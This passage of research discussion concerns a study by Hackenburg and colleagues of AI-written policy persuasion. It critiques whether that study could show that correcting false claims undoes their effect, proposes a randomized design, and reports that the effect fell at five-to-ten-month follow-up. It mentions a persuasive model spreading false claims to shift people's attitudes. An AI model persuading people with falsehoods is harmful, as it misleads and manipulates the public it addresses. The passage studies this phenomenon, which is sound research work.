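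Hackenburg and colleagues' study of expert humans and AI did not correct the false claims and then measure people's attitudes again, so it could not test whether correction undoes the effect of policy messages written by a model. The reversal after bunking is therefore weak evidence about what correction would do on policy issues. A comparable test would randomly assign people to receive a correction or an unrelated conversation after hearing from the persuasive model. It would also need a group that heard the same counterarguments without the false claims first. The difference between that group and the corrected one would show whether the false claims still had an effect after people knew they were false.

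A correction that came months later would also have less to undo. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, and 2,782 of them rated their attitudes a second time. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3).
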